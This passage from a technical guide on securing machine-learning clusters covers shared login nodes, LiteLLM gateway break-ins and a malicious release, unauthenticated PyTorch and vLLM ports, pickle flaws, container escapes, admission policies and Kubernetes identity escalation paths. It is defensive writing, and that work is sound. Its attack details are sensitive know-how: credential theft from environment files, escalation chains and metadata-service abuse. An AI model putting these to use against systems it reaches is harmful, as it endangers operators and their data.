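The login node is the weak point because many users share it. Guo and colleagues warn that users can see each other's commands and jobs, and may be able to use a port that someone else has opened. A notebook running on a login node without a password is therefore exposed even if it listens only on the loopback address, because everyone logged in there is on the same machine.

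In the 2024 architecture, administrators log in to the access zone first and continue from there to the management zone, so an intruder on a shared login node may be able to hijack their sessions too. In the stricter draft overlay, NIST advises that the administrators' path, through a bastion host for example, should not overlap with the users' path, and suggests separate networks for the two.

### When the gateway is the target

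A gateway needs credentials to act for its users, which makes it worth attacking. LiteLLM, for example, passes requests from a company's applications to model providers. It can hold a key for each provider, a master key for administrators, the "virtual keys" it issues to users, and the password to the database that stores the virtual keys.

The intruders in the LiteLLM case that Microsoft described in August 2026 got all of these. The gateway was open to the internet, and Microsoft thinks they came in through it, probably by combining two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a function meant for testing connections to tools. The other, in the underlying web framework, could let a request skip the login. The intruders found the keys and the database password in `/proc/1/environ`, a file where Linux shows the settings a container's main program started with. Their script tried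 three programs to send the keys out, in case one was missing or blocked.

Besides copying the database's keys and installing a miner, the attackers planted a program disguised as a system service. They also added their own SSH key to a service account, which would have let them back in after someone deleted the miner. Wiz recorded similar credential theft and mining on decoy servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

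Attackers compromised a second gateway in June 2026, perhaps by a much simpler route. The gateway was a rented machine on Amazon's cloud, named LiteLLM-Proxy. Its cloud role gave it access to Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models for customers. The security company Darktrace was monitoring the machine, and KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces Darktrace's analysis. The machine's SSH port was open to the internet, and Darktrace saw many short connections that looked like password guessing. On June 12, the machine downloaded 3.42 megabytes from a server that appeared to host cryptocurrency-mining software. Minutes later it began contacting a mining pool, a service that divides the work among many miners.

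Darktrace couldn't confirm that any guess had succeeded, and found no evidence that the intruders had used a known LiteLLM flaw. The next day, someone used another account's long-lived key to try to list and call Bedrock models, but Darktrace couldn't link this to the mining. The only confirmed loss is computing time, though the machine's role could have given the intruders much more. Sean Malone, head of security at BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that he had seen the same pattern since at least 2018. The case is good evidence that ordinary attacks can compromise gateways, but it does little to show that these intruders knew or cared what they had found.

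In October 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM's users through an update. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM's staff accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. They removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. The platform needed only permission to propose code changes, but this token gave it full control of every repository.

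The attacker used the token to collect others, including two engineers' tokens, and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish, and the attacker posed as two engineers. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

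LiteLLM version 1.107.0, which appeared on October 21, stole credentials through a Python startup hook, code that runs whenever Python starts, even in a program that never uses LiteLLM (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). LiteLLM stopped the downloads from PyPI after an hour and 43 minutes and removed the container images about an hour later. By then there had been about 49,000 downloads, according to Wiz (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which models stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

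### Making a gateway worth the risk

A model gateway is worthwhile if its operator protects it much better than an average application. If 40 applications each use three providers directly, there are 120 stored provider keys to steal, and nobody has a complete record of who sent what. A gateway cuts the 120 keys to three, but one break-in can expose them all. Microsoft recommends treating the gateway as a "Tier-0" secrets store, a label for the systems on which the security of all the others depends.

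Prompt patching would probably have stopped the break-in that Microsoft investigated, but it could have let in the October attack. On October 14, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new LiteLLM flaws and advised users to patch immediately. A week later, the newest version, 1.107.0, was malicious. An operator can reduce this risk by installing only named versions and holding routine updates in the package mirror for a few days. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious version. Urgent security fixes can't wait as long, so somebody has to check them by hand.

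Keeping the administration interface off the internet makes any delay safer. Customers only need to reach the address that accepts prompts. The administration pages, the test functions and the machine's SSH port can all sit behind a VPN or bastion host. LiteLLM normally serves prompts and administration from the same port, so a firewall rule for that port can't separate them. The operator needs a proxy in front that forwards only the prompt paths. Such a proxy would probably have kept Microsoft's intruders away from the test function. If the intruders at the Bedrock gateway got in through SSH, a closed SSH port would have stopped them.

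Each user should also have a separate virtual key with a spending limit. If someone steals a key from a laptop, they can spend only up to that user's limit, and the operator can revoke the key without affecting other users. Separate keys help much less if an intruder compromises the gateway itself, because the intruder can copy all of them, along with the provider keys. Microsoft therefore also recommends moving the provider keys from the program's environment to a managed secret store and limiting what the gateway can read in its database.

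Finally, the gateway's host should have no standing cloud role, which any program on the machine could use at any time. An operator can instead give the gateway program its own identity, with short-lived credentials and permission to call only the models its users need. Someone who guesses an SSH password and logs in to a different account on that machine then finds no cloud credentials at the metadata service. An intruder who takes over the gateway program itself can still call those models, but can't open the company's storage or create new accounts.

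## Isolation between jobs inside the cluster

A gateway controls who may start a job, but a running job shares a network, and often a machine, with other people's jobs. If the job is malicious, or an attacker takes it over, the closed perimeter no longer helps, because the attacker's connections come from inside. The damage then depends on how strictly the other jobs check traffic from inside the cluster, and most machine learning software does not check it at all.

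### Trust between the machines of one job

The fine-tuning job on eight machines probably uses PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks. One machine opens a small shared store on a network port, and the other seven connect to it to find each other. The machines then exchange gradients directly. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, none of this software checks authorisation or encrypts messages, because doing so would slow it down. It accepts connections from anywhere and runs any work it receives, so anyone on the same network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the job.

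PyTorch does not count this as a vulnerability. After someone reported a way to run code through these features, Debian marked the entry a "non issue" in *CVE-2024-48063* because PyTorch documents the features as internal only. Ray's maintainers made the same argument for their open Jobs API. The argument holds only if everything on the internal network is trustworthy, which is rarely true of a cluster that runs notebooks.

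The security page of vLLM, a widely used model server, describes all traffic between its nodes as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. It also warns that PyTorch's store listens on all of a machine's addresses by default. vLLM can open a store even when it runs on a single machine, so an operator who has never set up a multi-machine server may still have such a port open. vLLM's API key protects only part of the server. Without a key, any pod that can reach the server can call `/pause` to stop it answering or `/update_weights` to change the model.

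When vLLM runs on Ray, it treats the entire Ray cluster as one trust domain, so any code in the cluster is trusted as much as the main server process. By default, vLLM copies most of that process's environment variables to every worker, including any passwords among them. According to Ray's security page, encrypting the cluster's traffic does not replace an isolated network.

The boundary therefore has to go around the whole job. A network policy like the one for the `finetune` cluster does this for ordinary traffic. But large training jobs often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads and writes another machine's memory without involving the operating system. RDMA has no encryption or authentication of its own, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) points out. Kubernetes network policies usually take effect in the operating system, so RDMA traffic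 bypasses them. The operator has to divide the RDMA network separately, with partitions in the switches or with the cloud provider's firewall.

### Unsafe messages in inference engines

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Oligo Security found nearly the same flaw in several inference engines, the programs that run trained models. The engines accepted connections from anyone on the network and read the messages they received in Python's pickle format, which can carry executable code. *ShadowMQ*, Oligo's report, lists engines from Meta, NVIDIA and Modular, along with vLLM and SGLang. The flaw spread because developers copied code from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, for example, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

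Meta and Modular switched to formats that hold only data. NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from someone who holds a shared key. SGLang's fixes were incomplete when Oligo published its findings, and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve had none. Oligo counts vLLM as fixed because its newer engine is safe. In their advisory, OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, the vLLM maintainers say they decided not to repair the old engine, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advise anyone who still runs it across several machines to use a secure network.

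Oligo also found thousands of such message ports open to the internet, some clearly on production servers. But most of the risk is probably inside clusters, where an outside scan can't detect the ports and any compromised job can reach them.

### What encrypting the traffic costs

Encryption keeps others from reading the gradients, but a neighbouring job can still connect unless the machines also authenticate each other. The overhead of encryption depends mainly on which hardware performs it.

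A CPU can't encrypt traffic quickly enough to keep up with a fast network. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) measured about 3,600 megabytes per second when the CPU encrypted large RDMA transfers, roughly 7% of what a 400-gigabit network card can carry. Encrypting on the network card added only 25 nanoseconds of delay. AWS's *Data protection*, part of Amazon's guidance for supercomputing in its cloud, says that some machine types encrypt all traffic between them in hardware with no loss of network performance. However, AWS warns that encrypting traffic between containers on its managed training service can make distributed training slower and more expensive, depending on how much the machines communicate. Ray's *TLS Authentication* reports a large overhead for small workloads and a relatively smaller one for large workloads, but gives no figures.

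Measurements are better for traffic between GPUs in the same machine. They come from confidential computing, a mode where the hardware encrypts data leaving the processor and GPU packages so even the machine's owner can't read it. The main overhead in training is collective communication, in which every GPU takes part. In an all-reduce, for example, the GPUs add up their gradients and each receives the total.

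Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, emulated this encryption in software because NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for it. In the usual ring all-reduce, *n* GPUs pass data along in 2(*n* − 1) steps. Each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another at every step, for a total of 4(*n* − 1) operations. The language model GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per training step. Training took 41.6 times as long as without encryption, and about 3 times as long after the researchers bundled the gradients into fewer, larger messages. They gave each GPU only one training example at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the communication.

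Hardware has since cut the cost to a fraction of that. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight B200 GPUs in one machine, with the mode on and off:

| Model | Step time, off | Step time, on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
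| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypted collectives. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a 16% drop that the paper reports as 10%. They explain the 24% by saying that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the rest of the step, so communication takes up more of it. But the 8-bit run was slower even without encryption, so something else must contribute. The overhead for serving a model was much lower, about 3% on eight GPUs for a typical load.

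The authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat it. They used only one machine, which is a larger limitation. With the mode on, network cards can't transfer data directly to or from GPU memory, so traffic between machines has to pass through both processors. A job on 64 machines could therefore lose considerably more than 13%.

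An isolated network provides most of the benefit of separating jobs and barely slows them down. Encryption is worth adding where the network hardware can do it without slowing traffic. Confidential computing is for operators who distrust whoever runs the machines.

### Units of separation

| Unit | What it separates | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory | Access to the same user's files and other processes |
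| Container | Files, processes and network address | Attacks on the shared kernel or GPU driver |
| Virtual machine | The kernel and, usually, the GPU driver | Attacks on the hypervisor, or on anything the network lets it reach |
| Node | All the hardware in one machine | Attacks over the network or through shared storage |
| Namespace | Names, roles, quotas and network rules | Container escapes, since its pods may share nodes with other namespaces |
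| Cluster | The control plane | Attacks through a shared cloud account, storage or network |

Namespaces isolate jobs less than people often assume. By default, a pod in one namespace can connect to any pod in another. A namespace becomes useful for isolation when the operator attaches network rules to it and gives it its own nodes.

Customers who share a single model server are even less isolated from each other. To save work, vLLM can store its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. The second response then begins sooner, so one customer can guess the opening of another's prompt and test the guess by timing the response. In research cited in vLLM's documentation, this signal was almost perfectly reliable for openings of only eight tokens (word fragments). An operator can keep customers' stored calculations apart by giving each customer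 a secret value, but according to the documentation this is not an isolation boundary either. The documentation recommends a separate server for each customer who needs one.

### Shared kernels and shared drivers

A kernel flaw can let a program escape from any container, and giving the container a GPU adds to the risk. The container then needs access to the GPU driver, a large and complicated program that runs with the kernel's privileges. A helper with administrator rights on the host has to set up that access before the container starts.

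In 2025, researchers at Wiz found a flaw in this helper, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The helper trusted settings from the container image, so a malicious image could make it run the attacker's code as the host's administrator. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which has a severity of 9.0 out of 10 and affected versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz reported it in May, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. Wiz demonstrated the escape from the container in a test and reports no real attacks that used it.

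The attack worked whether or not the host was open to the internet, because the attacker only needed someone to run the image. On a cloud service that runs customers' containers on shared GPU machines, the attacker could be a customer. Wiz had already used similar escapes to reach customer data at two such services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that operators should never rely on containers alone and should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security, but PyTorch's developers also warn, in the documentation for their model server, TorchServe, that running an untrusted model archive in a container "does not guarantee isolation" (PyTorch).

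If each job had run in its own virtual machine, the malicious image would have given the attacker control of a machine that contained only their own job. The hypervisor can assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine, which then runs its own copy of the driver. GPU calculations still run at nearly full speed because they go straight to the hardware. The main drawbacks are that virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, and that several small jobs can't easily share a GPU.

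### Admission control

Admission control is a check the orchestrator applies to each new workload before it may run. The following Kubernetes policy refuses privileged pods, which have almost all the host's powers, pods that mount the host's own files, and images from outside an approved registry:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: safe-pods
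spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: [""]
        apiVersions: ["v1"]
        operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
        resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
    - name: all
      expression: >-
        object.spec.containers +
        object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([]) +
        object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
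  validations:
    - expression: >-
        variables.all.all(c,
        !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false))
      message: Privileged containers are not allowed.
    - expression: >-
        object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v, !has(v.hostPath))
      message: Host mounts are not allowed.
    - expression: >-
        variables.all.all(c,
        c.image.startsWith('registry.example.com/approved/'))
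      message: Use an image from the approved registry.
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: safe-pods
spec:
  policyName: safe-pods
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
        - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
          operator: NotIn
          values: [kube-system, gpu-operator]
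```

Kubernetes stores the policy but does not enforce it without the second part, the binding. The binding exempts two namespaces whose pods need host access to install drivers and other system software. Anyone who can create pods in those namespaces can bypass the policy.

| Pod | Decision |
|---|---|
| Training job with an approved image | Admit |
| The same job, mounting the node's root directory | Refuse |
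| Notebook with an image from a public registry | Refuse |
| Approved image with `hostNetwork: true` | Admit |

The last row shows a gap in the policy. A pod with that setting uses the node's network address, so it can reach services that listen only on the node's loopback address, and many network policies don't apply to it. The "baseline" level of Kubernetes' built-in Pod Security Standards blocks this setting, along with privileged pods and host mounts. An operator should enforce that level as well and treat the image rule as the policy's main contribution.

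The image rule is also the only one of the three that could have stopped the container toolkit attack, since the malicious pod needed no special privileges. Its value depends on who can add images to the approved registry. Admission control only checks pods, so it misses jobs that start in the existing pods of a running Ray cluster.

### Quotas and dedicated node pools

A quota caps what a namespace can request. With `requests.nvidia.com/gpu: "16"`, an attacker using a stolen account in that namespace can occupy at most 16 GPUs. This limits theft of compute and stops one team from crowding out the rest, but the team's pods may still run on the same nodes as other teams' pods.

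A dedicated node pool is a group of machines reserved for one kind of workload. In Kubernetes, the operator marks these machines with a taint, which keeps out any pod without a matching toleration. The toleration only permits a pod to run there, so the pod also needs a selector that restricts it to the pool. Anyone who writes a pod's specification can add the toleration, so an admission rule has to limit who may use it.

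Reserved machines sit idle when their owners have nothing to run. If 16 reserved GPUs cost $2 an hour each and are busy 30% of the time, the idle time costs 16 × 0.7 × 720 × $2 = $16,128 in a 30-day month.

### Three workloads

Suppose a company has a pretraining run, a pool of notebooks and a reinforcement learning run in which a model practises programming. All three could run in containers on the same machines, but they need different boundaries.

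The pretraining run uses 512 GPUs in 64 machines for 30 days, with reviewed code and the company's own data. It should have a dedicated node pool and its own partition of the fast network. Containers are fine for packaging the software, because an escape would lead only to a machine that already belongs to the run. This arrangement doesn't slow the run, and it leaves little capacity unused because the run keeps every GPU busy. At $2 per GPU-hour, the month's computing costs 512 × 720 × $2 = $737,280. If confidential computing made the run take 13% longer, it would add about $96,000, and probably more across 64 machines. The company should pay that only if it doesn't trust the provider with its weights. The remaining danger is that a malicious package in the approved image would run on all 64 machines at once.

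The notebook pool serves two teams whose members install whatever packages they need. A virtual machine for each researcher would be safer, but each would tie up a whole GPU even when its owner wasn't using it. A reasonable compromise is one eight-GPU machine per team, with a container for each researcher. A container escape then exposes only the work of teammates, who can mostly read each other's data anyway, because the other team is on different hardware. The drawback is that teams can't share spare GPUs. If one team needs ten and the other needs two, some of the first team's work has to wait while six GPUs sit idle. If a team's members can't trust each other with their data, each researcher needs a virtual machine, even though that leaves more GPUs idle.

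The reinforcement learning run needs the strongest boundary, because nobody reviews the code the model writes before it runs. According to vLLM's documentation, vLLM's optional demonstration tool runs model-written Python in a container that has no network isolation by default. The code may therefore be able to reach PyTorch's unauthenticated ports, and through them the machines that hold the weights.

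The company should therefore run training on dedicated GPU nodes and the model's code on separate machines without GPUs, in a fresh virtual machine for each task. OpenAI has also moved to virtual-machine sandboxes. Network rules must block connections from these sandboxes to the training nodes, since a virtual machine alone doesn't limit what its programs can contact. The trainer should collect results as plain text, because loading a pickled object from a sandbox would let the model's code run on the trainer.

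If a virtual machine takes 2 seconds to start and a task runs for 40 seconds, startup adds 5% to the task's time. The company can avoid most of that delay by keeping some virtual machines ready, though this leaves memory and processors idle. These machines cost far less than GPUs, so isolating tasks this way costs little compared with the training run it protects. Isolating tasks that need a GPU, such as writing faster GPU code, costs more because each virtual machine needs a whole GPU.

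## Least-privilege identities for jobs, services and people

A job in its own virtual machine can still read every dataset in the company if its account has permission to. Isolation limits which systems a job can attack, but what the job can get from those systems through ordinary requests depends on its identity.

### Identities and the secrets that prove them

Kubernetes calls a program's identity a service account and keeps it inside one namespace. A user's identity applies across the whole cluster and usually comes from the company's staff directory. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, one reason to separate the two is that creating a user account often involves a lengthy business process. A team can create a service account for a single task whenever it needs one, which makes least privilege easier to apply.

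Nodes have identities too. Each node runs the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that starts pods, which identifies itself to the API server as `system:node:<node-name>`. A rented machine usually also has a cloud role. Jobs running on a machine can often use its identities.

An identity is a name, such as `system:serviceaccount:team-a:finetune-job`, that can safely be public. A program proves it may use the name with a token or key, which must stay secret. Replacing a stolen token or key ends the thief's access, but only narrow permissions limit what the thief can do before anyone notices.

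### How a pod gets its token

1. A user submits a pod. If its specification names no service account, the API server assigns the one called `default`, which exists in every namespace.
2. Unless the specification or the account forbids it, the API server adds a small volume to the pod to hold a token.
3. The scheduler picks a node. The kubelet there requests a token for the pod through an API function called TokenRequest.
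4. The API server returns a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of fields with a digital signature.
5. The kubelet writes the token to a file that the pod's containers can read. It requests a new one once 80% of the token's lifetime has passed, or after 24 hours.

The main fields look like this, with times taken from the example in Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.example.com",
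  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:team-a:finetune-job",
  "aud": ["https://kubernetes.default.svc"],
  "iat": 1700077413,
  "exp": 1731613413,
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "pod": {"name": "finetune-0"},
    "warnafter": 1700081020
  }
}
```

`iss` names the cluster that issued the token, and `sub` names the account it represents. `aud`, the audience, lists the services that should accept it. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for the current tokens, explains that older tokens had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. If a job logs in to a password store with a token whose audience is `vault`, an intruder in the store can't use that token at the API server. This protection depends on each service checking `aud`.

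`iat` and `exp` are the issue and expiry times in seconds. The kubelet requested this token for 3,607 seconds, about an hour, but `exp` − `iat` is 1731613413 − 1700077413 = 31,536,000 seconds, or a year. When Kubernetes introduced expiring tokens, many programs read their token only once, at startup, and would have failed an hour later. The API server therefore extends these tokens to a year by default and stores the original deadline in `warnafter`. Requests after that deadline still succeed, but the API server marks them as stale in the audit log. On EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, the extended period is 90 days, according to AWS's *Grant Kubernetes workloads access to Amazon using Kubernetes Service Accounts*.

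The API server also starts rejecting a token 60 seconds after its pod's deletion time, so the year-long expiry matters little for a job that runs for a day. It matters more for a notebook server that runs for months, because a thief who copies a token in the first week can use it until the pod is gone. Kubernetes keeps no record of the tokens it issues and can't revoke them individually. To invalidate a stolen token, the operator has to delete the pod, or delete and recreate the service account, which invalidates all the account's tokens.

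### Exchanging the token for cloud credentials

A cloud storage service doesn't accept Kubernetes tokens directly. With workload identity federation, the cloud trusts tokens signed by another system and exchanges them for its own short-lived credentials, so the cluster doesn't have to store a permanent cloud key.

The operator first registers the cluster with the cloud as an identity issuer, and the cluster publishes the public keys that verify its signatures. CloudOptimo's *Kubernetes Workload Identity* describes Amazon's older version of the exchange. The pod receives a token with the audience `sts.amazonaws.com` and sends it to Amazon's token service. The service verifies the signature and checks `sub` and `aud` against the role's trust policy, a rule that defines who may use the role. If they match, it returns temporary credentials.

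EKS Pod Identity, the newer version, uses an agent on each node to fetch the pod's credentials. The pod's token has the audience `pods.eks.amazonaws.com` and lasts 24 hours, according to AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*. On Google's Kubernetes service, a metadata server on each node intercepts requests to 169.254.169.254, exchanges the pod's token for an access token and returns the access token, which lasts an hour by default.

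Deleting a compromised pod doesn't immediately end its cloud access. A service that checks only the signature and expiry date of the pod's token will keep accepting it until it expires, and credentials the service has already issued also remain valid until they expire.

Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* warns that two clusters in the same project share identities if their namespaces and service accounts have the same names. If the service account `finetune-job` in the namespace `team-a` is allowed to read customer data, anyone who can add a cluster to that project can create the same namespace and service account in the new cluster and read the data too. Putting the clusters in separate projects prevents this.

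SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that applies the same idea across clusters, clouds and ordinary servers. An identity is an address such as `spiffe://example.com/team-a/finetune-job`, where `example.com` is the trust domain, the set of systems that share a signing authority. A program requests proof of its identity from an agent on its own machine. It needs no password, because the agent identifies the calling program through the operating system or the kubelet and checks it against the operator's rules.

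A program can prove its identity with a JWT that names an audience or with a certificate for mutual TLS. The certificate is safer because the program shows that it has the matching private key without sending the key, so the receiving service can't reuse what it gets. A company with one cluster in one cloud probably gains little from SPIFFE over that cloud's own identity federation. SPIFFE is more useful when a job in a private data centre has to reach services in two clouds.

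### A minimal role for a training job

Suppose the job `finetune-job` reads one dataset, writes its checkpoints to one path and never calls the API server. On AWS, its cloud role needs two permissions:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-data/reviews-v3/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
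      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints/finetune-42/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

In Kubernetes, the job gets its own service account and no token for the API server:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: finetune-job
  namespace: team-a
automountServiceAccountToken: false
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: finetune-0
  namespace: team-a
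spec:
  serviceAccountName: finetune-job
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
    - name: train
      image: registry.example.com/approved/train:1.4
```

A single command, `aws eks create-pod-identity-association`, then ties the service account to the cloud role, according to Datadog Security Labs. The token that the pod exchanges for cloud credentials is mounted in a separate volume, so turning off automatic mounting of the default service account token doesn't affect it.

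| | Default pod | Minimal pod |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | `default`, shared with other pods in the namespace | `finetune-job`, for this job only |
| Token for the API server | Mounted in every container | None |
| Cloud credentials | The node's, if the pod can reach the metadata service | The job's own role |
| Storage it can read | Whatever the node's role allows | One dataset |
| Storage it can write | Whatever the node's role allows | One checkpoint path |

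The `default` account starts with almost no permissions. It becomes dangerous when somebody grants it a permission to get one program working, because every other pod that uses the account gets that permission too. Bernsen and Thomas therefore recommend a separate account for each Ray cluster, with no roles attached until it needs one. Whoever writes a pod's specification can still turn the token back on, because the pod's setting overrides the account's, but the token is nearly useless if the account has no roles.

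With the minimal role, the job can't list the files in the dataset, so it needs a file of their names. To resume from a checkpoint, it also needs permission to read that path. It can overwrite its own earlier checkpoints, so the bucket should keep old versions. Amazon's software libraries check several places for credentials and use the first they find, so if an old key is left in the container's environment, the job may keep running with that key's wider access instead of the new role.

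### Effective privilege as reachability

An identity's effective privilege is its own permissions plus those of every identity it can obtain. To work it out, draw each identity as a point, with an arrow from A to B wherever A's permissions let it act as B. If P(B) is the set of permissions that B holds directly and R(A) contains A and every point reachable from it, then

E(A) = the union of P(B) over all B in R(A).

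Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists many permissions that create such arrows. Three of them are enough to take over this small cluster:

| Account | Namespace | Its own permission | Which account it can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notebook` | `team-a` | Create pods in `team-a` | `pipeline`, by starting a pod that runs as it |
| `pipeline` | `team-a` | Request tokens for accounts in `ops` | `backup` |
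| `backup` | `ops` | List secrets in all namespaces | `installer`, whose permanent token is among them |
| `installer` | `platform` | Everything | Any account |

A researcher's notebook needs to start jobs, so a reviewer wouldn't object to the `notebook` account's one permission. But the arrows run from `notebook` to `pipeline`, `backup` and `installer`, so anyone who takes over the notebook controls the cluster. `kubectl auth can-i --list` shows only an account's own permissions, so the reviewer has to run it for every account along the way to find this path.

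Moving `pipeline` to its own namespace is better than deleting the installer's permanent token or taking away the notebook's permission to create pods. A pod can run only under a service account from its own namespace, so the notebook could no longer create pods that run as `pipeline`, and researchers could work as before. Deleting the token would remove only the last step in the attack path, and the notebook could still read every other secret in the cluster. Taking away the permission would stop researchers from working.

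A graph that only shows which single account can take over another misses attacks that combine permissions from several accounts. For example, someone who can both request and approve a certificate can create one in another user's name. If those two permissions belong to separate accounts, neither account can do this alone, but an intruder who controls both can. A thorough check therefore pools all the permissions an intruder could have gained so far, looks for other identities those permissions give access to, adds their permissions to the pool, and repeats until it finds no more.

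Some Kubernetes permissions grant more access than their names suggest. The `list` permission on secrets returns their contents, not just their names. The `get` permission on `nodes/proxy`, which operators have often granted to monitoring tools, sounds like read access but lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node. Those commands bypass admission control and the audit log. Kubernetes has offered narrower permissions for monitoring as a stable feature since version 1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026).

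### The node identity that every pod can borrow

A minimal role doesn't limit a job that can also use the node's role. By default, pods on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DigitalOcean machines can reach the metadata service, according to SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices*. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* describes how the node's role on EKS can pull every container image in the account and list the account's machines. EKS also maps that role to the node's Kubernetes identity, so a pod that takes the role's credentials can contact the API server as the node's kubelet. Every pod on the machine therefore has an arrow to the node in the graph.

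Version 2 of Amazon's metadata service gives the operator a way to block this. The caller must first open a session, and the reply can cross only a set number of network hops. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches programs on the node's own network but is dropped before it enters a container with a separate network. AWS had to change the setting for new managed node groups because the limit of 1 broke containerised programs that needed metadata, as AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) explains. Operators who want the stricter limit have to set it themselves:

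```hcl
metadata_options {
  http_tokens                 = "required"
  http_put_response_hop_limit = 1
}
```

The node needs to require version 2 of the EC2 instance metadata service and set the hop limit to 1. If the node still accepts version 1, which has no sessions, pods can use that version, and if the hop limit is higher, they can use version 2.

Datadog Security Labs also suggests a network policy that blocks 169.254.169.254. Kubernetes network policies are additive, so another policy that allows all addresses would restore access. On EKS, the Pod Identity agent keeps working because it uses a different address, 169.254.170.23. On Google's service, the safe replacement uses 169.254.169.254, so the operator should leave that address reachable.

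Pods on the host's network bypass the hop limit, and Google's replacement metadata server doesn't intercept their requests either. An admission rule that rejects `hostNetwork: true` prevents this for ordinary jobs. On EKS, the tool MKAT can test whether pods can still get the credentials by starting a pod that tries.

The node's role should still have few permissions, because a program that escapes its container can use it. The kubelet has traditionally needed this role to download images for all its pods. Kubernetes' *KEP-4412* (2024) describes a feature, in beta since version 1.34, that lets the kubelet download each image under the pod's own identity instead.

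### What NodeRestriction and the audience restriction close

NodeRestriction is an admission check on what a kubelet's account may change. It works alongside node authorization, which limits what the account may read. Suppose an intruder has the identity of a node that runs one training pod and one storage driver:

| Request under the node's identity | Decision | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a secret that only pods on other nodes use | Refuse | Node authorization |
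| Remove the taint that reserves this node for one team | Refuse | NodeRestriction |
| Get a token for an account with no pod on this node | Refuse | Both |
| Get a token for the audience `vault`, which no pod here uses | Refuse | Audience restriction |
| Get the storage driver's token for the API server | Allow | No rule forbids it |

These limits apply only if the kubelet's account is in the group `system:nodes` and its username contains the node's name. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* warns that in some deployments all kubelets use a generic account, so the limits don't apply to them.

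Before the audience restriction, a kubelet could request a token for any audience, so an intruder could have used a node's identity to obtain a token for a cloud or password store that no pod on that node used. The restriction has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.33, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. It allows only audiences that pods on the node already use, plus any that an administrator has explicitly permitted.

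The restriction doesn't limit which of the node's service accounts the intruder can impersonate. Nearly every pod with a default token uses the API server's audience, so that audience is almost always available. As trackr.live points out, the restriction would very likely not have stopped the token requests at Hugging Face. An intruder who steals a node's identity can therefore gain the permissions of the most privileged pod on that node.

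### Storage drivers with cluster-wide rights

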